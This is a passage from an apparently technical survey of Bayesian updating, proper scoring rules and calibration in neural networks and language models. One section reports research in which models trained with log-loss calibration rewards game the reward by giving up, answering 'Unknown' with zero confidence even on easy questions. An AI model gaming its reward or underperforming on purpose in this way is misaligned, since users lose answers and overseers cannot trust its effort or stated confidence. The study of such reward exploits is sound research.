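The coin example shows how different the two processes are. Within a sequence, a first toss of heads is evidence about the coin, so the probability of heads on the next toss should rise from 0.6 to 2/3. The next training sequence uses a freshly picked coin, so the best first prediction is still 0.6. But when a sequence begins with heads, gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights, raises its first prediction for later sequences too. The size of each step depends on the learning rate, which developers choose for practical reasons. If a single weight sets the first prediction through the usual logistic function,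 one step moves the prediction from 0.6 to 0.69 at a learning rate of 1, and to 0.61 at a learning rate of 0.1. Over many sequences these small moves roughly cancel, and the prediction stays near 0.6.

Someone unsure how common each kind of coin is could conditionalize on every sequence as evidence about the mixture. Gradient descent does not generally do this either. A second step on the same training example usually changes the weights again, whereas conditionalizing a second time on the same evidence changes nothing.

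Genewein and colleagues show experimentally that changing a network's weights can do things that no prompt can. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 coin tosses, with each coin's probability of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best predictor for such data is Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. They then tried to adapt the networks to a new task, in which each coin is equally likely to have a 20 or an 80 percent chance of landing heads.

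No sequence of tosses can prepare a Bayesian with the original prior for this task. Each prompt leaves her credences with a single peak, around one bias, but the task requires two. After ten heads, for instance, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 0.92, but the right answer for the new task is 0.8. Genewein and colleagues also tried "soft prompts", made of arbitrary numbers that need not correspond to any token. These worked for a task with a single 20 percent coin but failed for the mixture of two coins. Several methods of adjusting the weights reached the best possible performance on both tasks.

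Some researchers have found approximate links between weight changes and Bayesian inference. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) considers training with a constant learning rate, which keeps the weights fluctuating. With suitable settings, the distribution of these fluctuations approximates a Bayesian posterior. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and Skalse (2020) estimated how often training ends with a network that computes a particular function, and compared this with the probability that random weights would give the same function, conditional on fitting the training data. The two were strongly correlated, but they differed in ways that depended on the training settings. Neither result equates a step of gradient descent with conditionalization.

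### Tests with known answers

It is hard to tell whether a model's predictions on ordinary text are Bayesian, because nobody knows the correct probability of the next word. Agarwal and colleagues therefore built artificial tasks, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", where they could calculate the correct answer at every step. Every training batch contained new problems, and there were far too many possible ones for a network to memorize.

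In the first task, a random rule pairs each of 20 input symbols with a different output symbol. The network sees some of the pairs and must predict the output for a new input. After five pairs, the Bayesian answer divides the probability equally among the 15 unused outputs. The task tests whether the network can eliminate hypotheses.

The second task uses hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a visible symbol in each. The network receives the probabilities that govern the system, followed by a series of symbols. It must combine each new symbol with the evidence from earlier ones, while allowing for the chance that the hidden state has changed.

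The main measure of error is the average gap, in bits, between the entropy of the network's probabilities and the entropy of the correct ones. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) A small transformer with 2.7 million weights had an error of 0.003 bits on the first task. On the second, its error was 0.000075 bits on 20-symbol sequences, the length used in training. The procedure it had learned carried over to longer sequences, though less precisely, with an error of 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 at 50.

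A network can have the right entropy but the wrong probabilities if it is as confident as it should be, but in the wrong answer. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions. On the second task, they report an average divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance (the largest disagreement about the probability of any set of outcomes) of 0.018. These figures are inconsistent, because a divergence that small implies an average distance of at most 0.0074, but either figure would mean a close match.

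They also compared the transformer with three other kinds of network. An LSTM is an older design that reads tokens in order and carries a fixed-size memory. Mamba is newer and also has a fixed-size memory, but the current input has more control over what it keeps. The last was a plain feedforward network, which received the whole context at once. A third task tested recall, in which the networks received 16 pairs of cues and targets and then had to give the target for a particular cue.

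| Network | Elimination (error in bits) | Hidden states (error in bits) | Recall (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

All four networks were trained on log loss, and by the theorem, the best predictor for each task is the same for every network. The differences must therefore come from the architecture and the training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute them to the operations each task requires. Eliminating hypotheses only requires storing which outputs have appeared, which an LSTM can do. Tracking hidden states requires updating a set of probabilities at every step, and recall requires finding an earlier item by its content.

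The training details also mattered. The transformer in the comparison had an error of 0.049 bits on hidden states, more than 600 times that of the separately tuned transformer of almost the same size. Agarwal and colleagues therefore say their table records what the networks achieved under standard training, not what they could achieve.

In a fourth task, the networks had to infer the slope of a noisy linear relationship in three dimensions from six examples. The transformer diverged from the Bayesian answer by 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 for the feedforward network.

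Another experiment shows why a low training loss is weak evidence about performance in unfamiliar contexts. The researchers trained a transformer whose top two layers lacked attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens. On hidden-state sequences of the training length, its error was 0.0016 bits. At 50 symbols, its error was 1.79 bits, about 60 times that of the full transformer.

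### Inferring what kind of rule is at work

In these tasks, the kind of problem is fixed in advance. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, asked whether transformers can also infer the kind of rule from the data. In half their sequences, the rule adds a fixed number to every input from 0 to 15, starting again from 0 after 15. In the other half, the rule pairs inputs and outputs arbitrarily.

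The first pair doesn't help distinguish an addition rule from an arbitrary one, since some addition rule fits any pair. A second pair that fits the same addition rule has probability 1 if the rule is addition and 1/15 if it is arbitrary, so seeing one should raise the probability of addition from 0.5 to 15/16, or about 0.94. A third matching pair should raise it to 0.995.

A transformer with 2.8 million weights came fairly close to the Bayesian predictions, with an error of 0.12 bits. Larger ones reduced the error to 0.005 bits. But learning was abrupt. In one run, the network showed no sign of recognizing addition until after 80,000 training steps. Someone who had stopped the training earlier might have concluded that the network couldn't learn the task.

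The researchers then replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, and put a key at the start of each one. An ideal Bayesian would do just as well, because she could use the key to translate the symbols back. The transformer failed, with an error of 1.28 bits. It learned to rule out outputs already used but not to recognize addition. A network with 112 times as many weights still had an error of 1.17 bits, and training a mid-sized one for 500,000 steps did not help.

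In further tests, a separate network learned to read the key with perfect accuracy, but another network, trained to read the key and then add, was right only 18.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. When the symbols were arbitrary but kept the same meanings throughout training, the error on the original task fell to 0.009 bits. The networks could therefore learn each part of the computation, but they did not learn to combine the parts when the meanings kept changing.

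Changing symbols did not hurt the transformer's performance on rules that need no arithmetic. One such kind of rule swaps symbols in pairs, so if 3 goes to 9, 9 goes to 3. The transformer distinguished these rules from arbitrary ones with an error of about 0.01 bits, whether it saw numbers or changing symbols. It also distinguished pair-swapping rules from rules that move symbols in loops of three. In that test, its error in predicting outputs was 0.077 bits, but its implied probability for each kind of rule was off by only about 0.001.

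The networks failed to learn more complicated arithmetic even with ordinary numbers. For rules that multiply by one fixed number and then add another, the error was 1.11 bits, and it was 1.12 bits with a network nine times as large. Dalal and colleagues did not try training longer or introducing the task gradually, as they had when those methods helped with addition. They leave open whether these rules are unlearnable in principle or only with the training methods they used.

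These results show that ordinary training can produce nearly exact Bayesian updating in context, but can also yield predictions far from the Bayesian predictor's on tasks a person could describe in one sentence. Each network was trained only on the task being studied, so the results don't show how general-purpose language models update.

### What an uneven loss does to a classifier

Developers often modify log loss to reflect that some errors are worse than others. A doctor, for example, may think it far worse to miss a case of pneumonia than to raise a false alarm. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, studied how such changes affect a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their data included 112,120 images, of which about 1.3 percent showed pneumonia. They multiplied the log loss by a weight β when pneumonia was present and by 1 − β when it was absent,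 and trained the network with β at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. For each weight, they averaged the predictions of many training runs.

The weighted loss is not strictly proper unless the two weights are equal. If the probability of pneumonia given the image is γ, the expected loss of reporting a is −βγ ln a − (1 − β)(1 − γ) ln(1 − a). It is lowest at

a = βγ / [βγ + (1 − β)(1 − γ)].

With β at 0.99, a patient whose actual risk is 1.3 percent should get a score of about 0.57. Reporting this score is an example of what Greaves and Wallace call quasi-conditionalizing.

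The network's scores closely followed the formula. In the economists' terms, it behaved as if it updated by Bayes' rule and then minimized its expected loss. But the test requires only that replacing every instance of one score with another would not lower the loss. A network that ignored the images and gave every patient a score of 0.57 would also pass. The test therefore checks how the network reports what it has learned from the images, not how much it has learned.

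Caplin and colleagues tested the learning separately. If training found the best network it could for each loss, the network trained with β at 0.99 should do best when judged by that loss. For a fair comparison, they first used the formula to convert the other networks' scores. The network trained at 0.7 did better, with a loss of 0.01365 compared with 0.01370, and it also did best by the other two losses. The differences were small but statistically significant (p = 0.001). The results were consistent with a different model, in which the network acts as if some ways of learning were penalized more than others.

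In a follow-up, *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of making one class count 99 times as much as any other. They either put the weights into the training loss, or trained on plain log loss and adjusted the predictions afterwards. The second method gave a lower weighted loss in every application they tried. The average loss fell from 0.805 to 0.749, or 7 percent, for pneumonia, and by 27 percent for recognizing cats in a standard set of images.

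Their explanation is that uneven weights reduce the reward for learning. With weights of 99 to 1, the best score is 0.98 for a patient with a 30 percent risk and more than 0.99 for one with a 70 percent risk. Under plain log loss, the best scores are 0.3 and 0.7. With the uneven weights, a network gains little by telling these patients apart, although the difference might matter to a doctor.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives general conditions under which training without weights has this advantage. If weighting makes extra information less valuable to the learner, training without weights is at least as good as training with them for anyone who maximizes expected utility, whatever decision they face. The condition can fail for some weights. The argument also assumes that users can work out the right decision from a probability, and those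 who find this difficult may be better off with a system that has their priorities built in.

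## When does training with a proper scoring rule give calibrated outputs?

A doctor can base a decision on a network's probability of disease only if the network is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the disease occurs in such cases. Many people assume that training on a proper loss guarantees calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) call this a folklore belief in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. They find it in the user guide to scikit-learn, a popular software library, according to which logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it directly optimizes log loss.

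Training with a proper scoring rule does not guarantee calibrated outputs. The true probabilities have the lowest expected loss of all predictors, and they are calibrated. But training searches only the predictors that the model can represent, and these seldom include the true probabilities.

Logistic regression predicts the probability of an event from a number x with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(a + wx)), and training chooses a and w. In the counterexample from Błasiok and colleagues, half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Every case with x below −1 is therefore negative, every case with x above 1 is positive, and the cases in between are evenly split between the two.

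The log loss is lowest when a is 0 and w is about 1.45. With these values, the model outputs 70 percent at x = 0.58, but only half of the cases there are positive. At x = 1.5 it outputs 90 percent, and all of the cases there are positive.

| Predictor | Calibrated? | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | yes | 0.693 |
| Best logistic regression | no | 0.424 |
| True probabilities | yes | 0.347 |

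Logistic regression can represent the constant forecast by setting w to 0. That forecast is calibrated, but minimizing the loss gives a miscalibrated predictor instead.

### When no relabelling lowers the loss

A relabelling is a rule that replaces each of a model's outputs with another number, such as one that changes every 70 percent to 60 percent. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling would lower its expected loss over the actual distribution of cases.

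To prove this, we group the cases by the predictor's output v and write r(v) for the frequency of the event in each group. A relabelling gives each group a single new number, and because the scoring rule is strictly proper, the group's average loss is lowest only when that number is r(v). If the predictor is calibrated, r(v) already equals v, so no relabelling can lower the loss. If it is not, replacing each v with r(v) lowers the loss. This is Greaves and Wallace's proof with the predictor's output in place of the evidence.

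In the counterexample, changing every output between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5, and the rest to 0 or 1, would lower the loss from 0.424 to 0.347. Logistic regression cannot make this change because it can adjust only a and w. A decision tree, which sorts cases into groups and gives each group a probability, can make any such change by changing those probabilities.

Neural networks come somewhere between the two. They cannot represent every sudden jump, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gradual relabellings. These replace v with v + η(v), where the adjustment η(v) never changes faster than v does (mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz). The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that a gradual relabelling can achieve. The smooth calibration error is the largest average value of (y − v)η(v), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not,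 and η now ranges over gradual functions with values between −1 and 1. The theorem is that

(calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × (calibration error).

For example, if a forecaster always says 70 percent and the event happens 60 percent of the time, her calibration error is 0.1. The gap is 0.01, because saying 60 percent instead would lower her expected squared loss by that amount. A similar result holds for log loss when the adjustments are made to the logit, ln(v/(1 − v)), where v is the forecast probability. If no gradual adjustment of the logit could lower the expected log loss by more than 0.0002, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

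A network could carry out a gradual relabelling with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect one to be calibrated if it was trained until changes this simple no longer reduced its loss. The argument is heuristic, but it fits the history. Earlier image classifiers, which were trained on small datasets until they fitted the examples perfectly, were badly calibrated. Their loss was much lower on the training examples than on new ones, and calibration depends on the loss on new examples. Developers train current models on so much data that the two losses are nearly the same.

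### Calibration over meanings

Log loss scores a language model's token predictions, but a user wants to know how likely an answer is to be right, however the model words it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are also calibrated about the meaning of their answers. They had each model answer every question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches how often its most common answer is right, so that on questions where its confidence is 70 percent, that answer is right 70 percent of the time.

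They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. The models included base models, which have had only next-token training, and instruct models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base | well calibrated in nearly every test | underconfident |
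| Instruct | often overconfident | underconfident on school problems, overconfident on competition problems |

Model size made no clear difference to calibration. Base models with under a billion weights were about as well calibrated as large ones, though they were right less often. The method of further training did matter. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers with log loss were fairly well calibrated. A version trained further on preferences between pairs of answers, with a loss that is not proper, was much less well calibrated.

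The explanation extends the argument about relabelling. Suppose that on some questions a model puts 70 percent of its probability on its most likely answer, such as "Paris", counting every wording of that answer, but the answer is right only 60 percent of the time. Scaling down the probability of every wording until the total is 60 percent would lower the log loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that next-token training finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn.

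A network writes one token at a time, so it would have to start making this adjustment with the first token. That is easy only if the network can predict from the question alone which answer it will give. It usually can when asked for the capital of France, but not when it has to reason at length to solve a problem. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons for five base models to predict each model's distribution of answers before it wrote anything. The models tended to be well calibrated where the add-ons predicted well.

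Base models that reason were underconfident because, on school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right but often won by a modest margin. If the right answer came up in 30 of 50 attempts at every problem, the confidence would be 60 percent and the success rate 100 percent.

The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on a test of common human misconceptions.

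### Why rewarding correct answers leads to overconfidence

Developers often go on to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (Rewards are losses with the sign reversed, so here higher is better.)

Suppose a model cannot tell certain questions apart, and answer X is right for 60 percent of them and answer Y for the other 40 percent. If the model gives X with probability s, its expected reward is

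0.6s + 0.4(1 − s),

which is highest at s = 1. Training therefore pushes the model to give X every time, and anyone who measures its confidence by repeated sampling will find 100 percent. The expected reward is one minus the expected absolute error of s, so it has the same flaw as absolute error.

The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states in words. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess earns the same reward as a confident correct answer, and a wrong answer earns the same as an admission of ignorance. Guessing can therefore raise the model's reward but never lower it.

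Experiments support this. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares fine-tuning on log loss with a standard reinforcement-learning method. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct answers more but left the models overconfident, while fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. The overconfidence arose partly because the base models gave their final choice a high probability in nearly every attempt, which left few cautious attempts to reinforce. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that, in an overconfident model, the weight changes that raise the share of correct answers also tend to worsen calibration. It proposes rewarding the tokens that contain the reasoning separately from those that state the confidence.

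### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtract a Brier score from the reward. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

z − (q − z)².

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. One might worry that a model would do well by giving an answer it can tell is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. To see why it would not, let p be the probability that an answer is right. The expected Brier score of stating q is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected reward is

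p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence q = p, which gives p². This reward rises with p, from 0 for a deliberately wrong answer, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and honestly reporting the probability that it is right.

Not every proper score has this effect. With log loss, the expected reward for honestly stated confidence is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is about −0.19, which is less than the 0 earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong and given with zero confidence. The table gives the expected reward for a model that states its confidence honestly.

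| Chance of being right | Brier score | Twice the Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With log loss, giving up earns a higher expected reward than any honest attempt with less than a 65 percent chance of success. The same happens below 50 percent if the Brier score is doubled. Let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the loss from stating p when the answer is right and when it is wrong, and let λ be the reward for a correct answer. The slope of the expected reward for honesty, as p rises, is λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]. For the Brier score, the difference in brackets is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough to keep the slope from being negative. For log loss, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed λ is enough.

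Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both essential paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often be unsure. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error, sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and success rate across the bins.

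| Training | Correct answers | Calibration error | Brier score | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correct answers nearly always stated a confidence above 90 percent, so its calibration error was about equal to its share of wrong answers. On mathematics, RLCR reduced this error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy fell only from 72.9 to 72.7 percent. Changing the reward reduced the error more than changing the prompt did. Asking the model trained only for correct answers to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model reached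 0.09 without this analysis.

The improvement is smaller on unfamiliar questions, and other researchers have found a larger loss of accuracy. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison with models trained on mathematics. In one model, RLCR reduced the calibration error on other subjects from 0.50 to 0.20 but lowered the share of correct mathematics answers from 56.9 to 54.8 percent. In another model, it lowered that share from 59.5 to 52.1 percent.

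Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. It penalizes any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This reduced the error on other subjects to 0.16 and recovered most of the lost answers. But the combined reward is not proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with an even chance of being right earns the most by stating a confidence of 0.4 in its answer. Pushing models towards underconfidence may help on unfamiliar questions, where they tend to be overconfident, but it does not reward them for reporting their confidence honestly.

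Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, suggest why calibration carries over imperfectly to questions unlike the training data. They trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence followed their actual success rate. On other questions, it followed how consistently they gave the same answer. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects. They learned to track success later, and only for questions close to the training data. On other questions, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would therefore be confident in it.

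### Models that exploit the reward

Damani and colleagues tested whether a model would exploit the flaw in log loss. In an artificial task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. It was right 34.4 percent of the time when the reward included the Brier score. With log loss instead, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right. On the questions about paragraphs, log loss caused no such collapse, and 59.5 percent of answers were correct.

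Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found the same behaviour on ordinary datasets. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on similar questions after randomly removing two paragraphs from each, which made some questions much harder than others. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
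|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, where giving up has the greatest advantage, and fell more with log loss, which rewards giving up over a wider range of difficulty. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With log loss, the model also stopped answering many easy questions that it could have got right. When Tan and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, almost no answers were correct on any dataset.

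A bad incentive does not always have its full effect. On one set of advanced mathematics problems, both log loss and the doubled Brier score reduced the share of correct answers from about 40 or 50 percent to almost zero. On another set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier score did hardly any harm, even on problems that the model solved only 32 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning can reinforce an exploit only after the model has tried it by chance, and Tan and colleagues leave open when this happens.

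They also describe which rewards are safe. In a quiz where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns nothing, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. Many such quizzes with different thresholds can be combined, so that a model that states a confidence of c answers every quiz with a threshold below c. A model that states its confidence honestly answers only the quizzes where it expects to gain points, so its expected score is never below the zero it would get by always abstaining. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward.

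Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that favours both honesty and effort is a weighted combination of such quizzes, plus a fixed amount for a right answer and an equal or smaller one for a wrong answer. The construction is closely related to Schervish's theorem, which builds proper scores out of decisions with different thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to adjust how readily it abstains when the user changes the threshold t.

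The theorem allows log loss if its weight is small enough. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, so that giving up has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3 percent. The share of correct answers did not fall. Safe rewards can also penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently, and in most of the experiments, models leaned towards whichever mistake was penalized less.

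### Confidences that do not add up

RLCR scores one answer at a time, so the reward doesn't compare the confidences a model states for different answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to questions with only one right answer and added up the confidences. The totals were close to 1 on questions like those in training. On other datasets they were often above 1, though less so than for the model trained only on correct answers. A bettor whose credences in competing answers total more than 1 would be open to a sure loss.

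In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several answers, with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score. If a question has only one right answer, a further reward for correct formatting keeps the total confidence at or below 1. On a medical dataset where each patient's symptoms fit several diagnoses, lists of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by an ordinary RLCR model. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct less often, 43 percent of the time instead of 55 percent.

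### Calibration without attention to the evidence

Even perfect calibration shows little about how a model responds to evidence. For example, with the even mixture of coins A and B, a model that always gives heads a probability of 60 percent is calibrated. The theorem about relabelling allows this because a relabelling can change the model's outputs but cannot separate cases that have the same output.

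A calibrated model can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose a model predicts the third toss and treats two heads like two tails:

| First two tosses | Probability | Chance of heads next | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.627 |
| One of each | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Tails, tails | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.627 |

Heads follows 62.7 percent of the time when this model's forecast is 62.7 percent, and 56 percent of the time when its forecast is 56 percent. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it gives heads a higher probability after two tails than after one head and one tail. Its expected Brier score is 0.239, slightly better than the constant forecast's 0.240 but worse than the Bayesian forecast's 0.228. Since a calibrated model can still update incorrectly, tests of updating have to compare a model's predictions before and after it receives evidence.

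The same caution applies to RLCR, which lowered the Brier score on questions about paragraphs from 0.37 to 0.21. A model that was right 62.1 percent of the time and stated that confidence for every answer would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.235. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from learning the overall success rate. But RLCR did more than learn this rate. When Damani and colleagues compared correct answers with incorrect ones, the correct answer had the higher confidence in about 69 percent of pairs, while a constant confidence would do no better than chance.

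### Uncertainty about one's own probabilities

Calibration also doesn't measure how sure a forecaster is of her probabilities. Suppose one person knows that her coin is fair. Another knows only that her coin lands heads either 80 or 20 percent of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. Both give the next toss a 50 percent chance of heads, and both are calibrated, but the second could still learn which way her coin is biased. Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty from chance itself aleatoric.

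Some machine-learning methods try to capture the difference by training a model to output a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. For a coin of unknown bias, this distribution is meant to start wide and narrow to one value as the model learns the bias. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the usual losses do not reward a model for honestly reporting its uncertainty about the probability.

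The simplest such loss averages an ordinary score over the model's distribution. Suppose the distribution has mean m and variance V. Under the Brier score, the average loss on an outcome y is

(y − m)² + V.

The variance only adds to the loss, so the model minimizes its loss by reporting zero variance. After three heads in four tosses, a model gets the lowest loss by putting all its probability on the coin having exactly a 75 percent chance of heads. More tosses would change that percentage, but the model would still get the lowest loss by putting all its probability on a single value. Bengs and colleagues prove the same for every convex loss, including log loss.

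A common remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. The reported uncertainty then depends on the size of the penalty. In simulations with ten tosses of a fair coin, it was 0 bits with a very small penalty and 9.96 bits, out of a possible 9.97, with a large one. With the large penalty, it was still 4.87 bits after 100,000 tosses. Bengs and colleagues ask only that the reported uncertainty tend to shrink as data accumulate and finally settle on the truth. They prove that the loss does not meet this requirement if the penalty is too small or too large.

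These proofs cover the losses that researchers had proposed by then. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same three researchers generalize the proofs and conclude that no loss seems to reward honesty about epistemic uncertainty the way proper scores reward honest probabilities. The difficulty is that the training data contain only outcomes, not the probabilities behind them. A Bayesian who starts with a prior over biases and conditionalizes on each toss ends up with a distribution over biases, but its width depends on her prior, and no set of outcomes can show that her prior is the right one.

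Predicting pairs of outcomes partly solves this problem. The chance that two tosses of the same coin both land heads is 0.25 for the fair coin. For the coin of unknown bias, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, it is (0.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.34. Subtracting 0.5² = 0.25, the square of the chance of heads on a single toss, leaves 0 for the fair coin and 0.09 for the other. The 0.09 is the variance of the unknown bias, since 0.8 and 0.2 are each 0.3 away from 0.5. An ordinary proper loss can train a model to predict pairs, so it can also train the model to report this variance.

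*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) develops this idea into a training method that uses two independent answers to each question. In its experiments, the reported uncertainty matched the squared gap between the model's probability and the true one, even where the model fitted the data poorly. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies how to measure and correct errors in these uncertainty estimates, also using two outcomes per case.

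An event that happens only once has no second outcome to learn from. If a question has a single correct answer, a second correct label just repeats the first. If the model gives that answer a probability of p, the probability that both labels match it is also p, and the calculation gives p − p², which depends only on p.

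## Do language models update their credences as Bayes requires?

Updating is harder to test in general-purpose language models than in the small transformers, whose artificial tasks had known Bayesian answers. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a general-purpose model's credence. It could be the probability the model assigns to the next token, a number in its written answer, or an estimate that researchers extract from its internal activity.

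### Predictions that should not drift

Statisticians call data exchangeable if their order makes no difference to their probability. Tosses of the woman's coin are exchangeable, because "heads, tails, heads" is as probable as "tails, heads, heads". A Bayesian's predictions of such data have the martingale property: given the outcomes so far, she gives any result the same probability on the next occasion as on every later one. In symbols,

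p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k ≥ 1.

This holds because she treats the tosses as independent once the kind of coin is settled. Her probability of heads on any future toss is the average of the two coins' chances, weighted by her present credences. After one head, that is 2/3. We get the same answer for the third toss if we go by way of the second. She would give heads a probability of 0.72 after two heads and 0.56 after one of each, so her present probability of heads on the third toss is

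2/3 × 0.72 + 1/3 × 0.56 = 2/3.

Suppose a model made the same predictions except that it gave heads a probability of 0.8 after two heads. Its probability of heads on the third toss would then be 0.72, so its predicted probability of heads would rise, on average, as it read tosses it had generated. The martingale property is thus closely related to the reflection principle, with simulated data in place of future experience.

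Bruno de Finetti proved a converse for exchangeability. Anyone whose predictions treat an endless sequence as exchangeable predicts like a Bayesian with credences about some hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias. The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability. Suppose a forecaster always moves her probability of heads a tenth of the way towards the latest result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. She has the martingale property, because the change she should expect by her own probabilities is zero. But if she starts at 0.5, she gives heads 0.495 after "heads, tails" and 0.505 after "tails, heads". A Bayesian who considered the tosses exchangeable would give the same number in both cases.

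Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the first prominent test of this kind in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave six models, from Llama 2 with 7 billion weights to GPT-4, a series of outcomes from a simple random process. They had each model continue the series many times and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian. After 50 tosses of a biased coin, continuations of 25 tosses mostly stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Continuations of 100 tosses left that range more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

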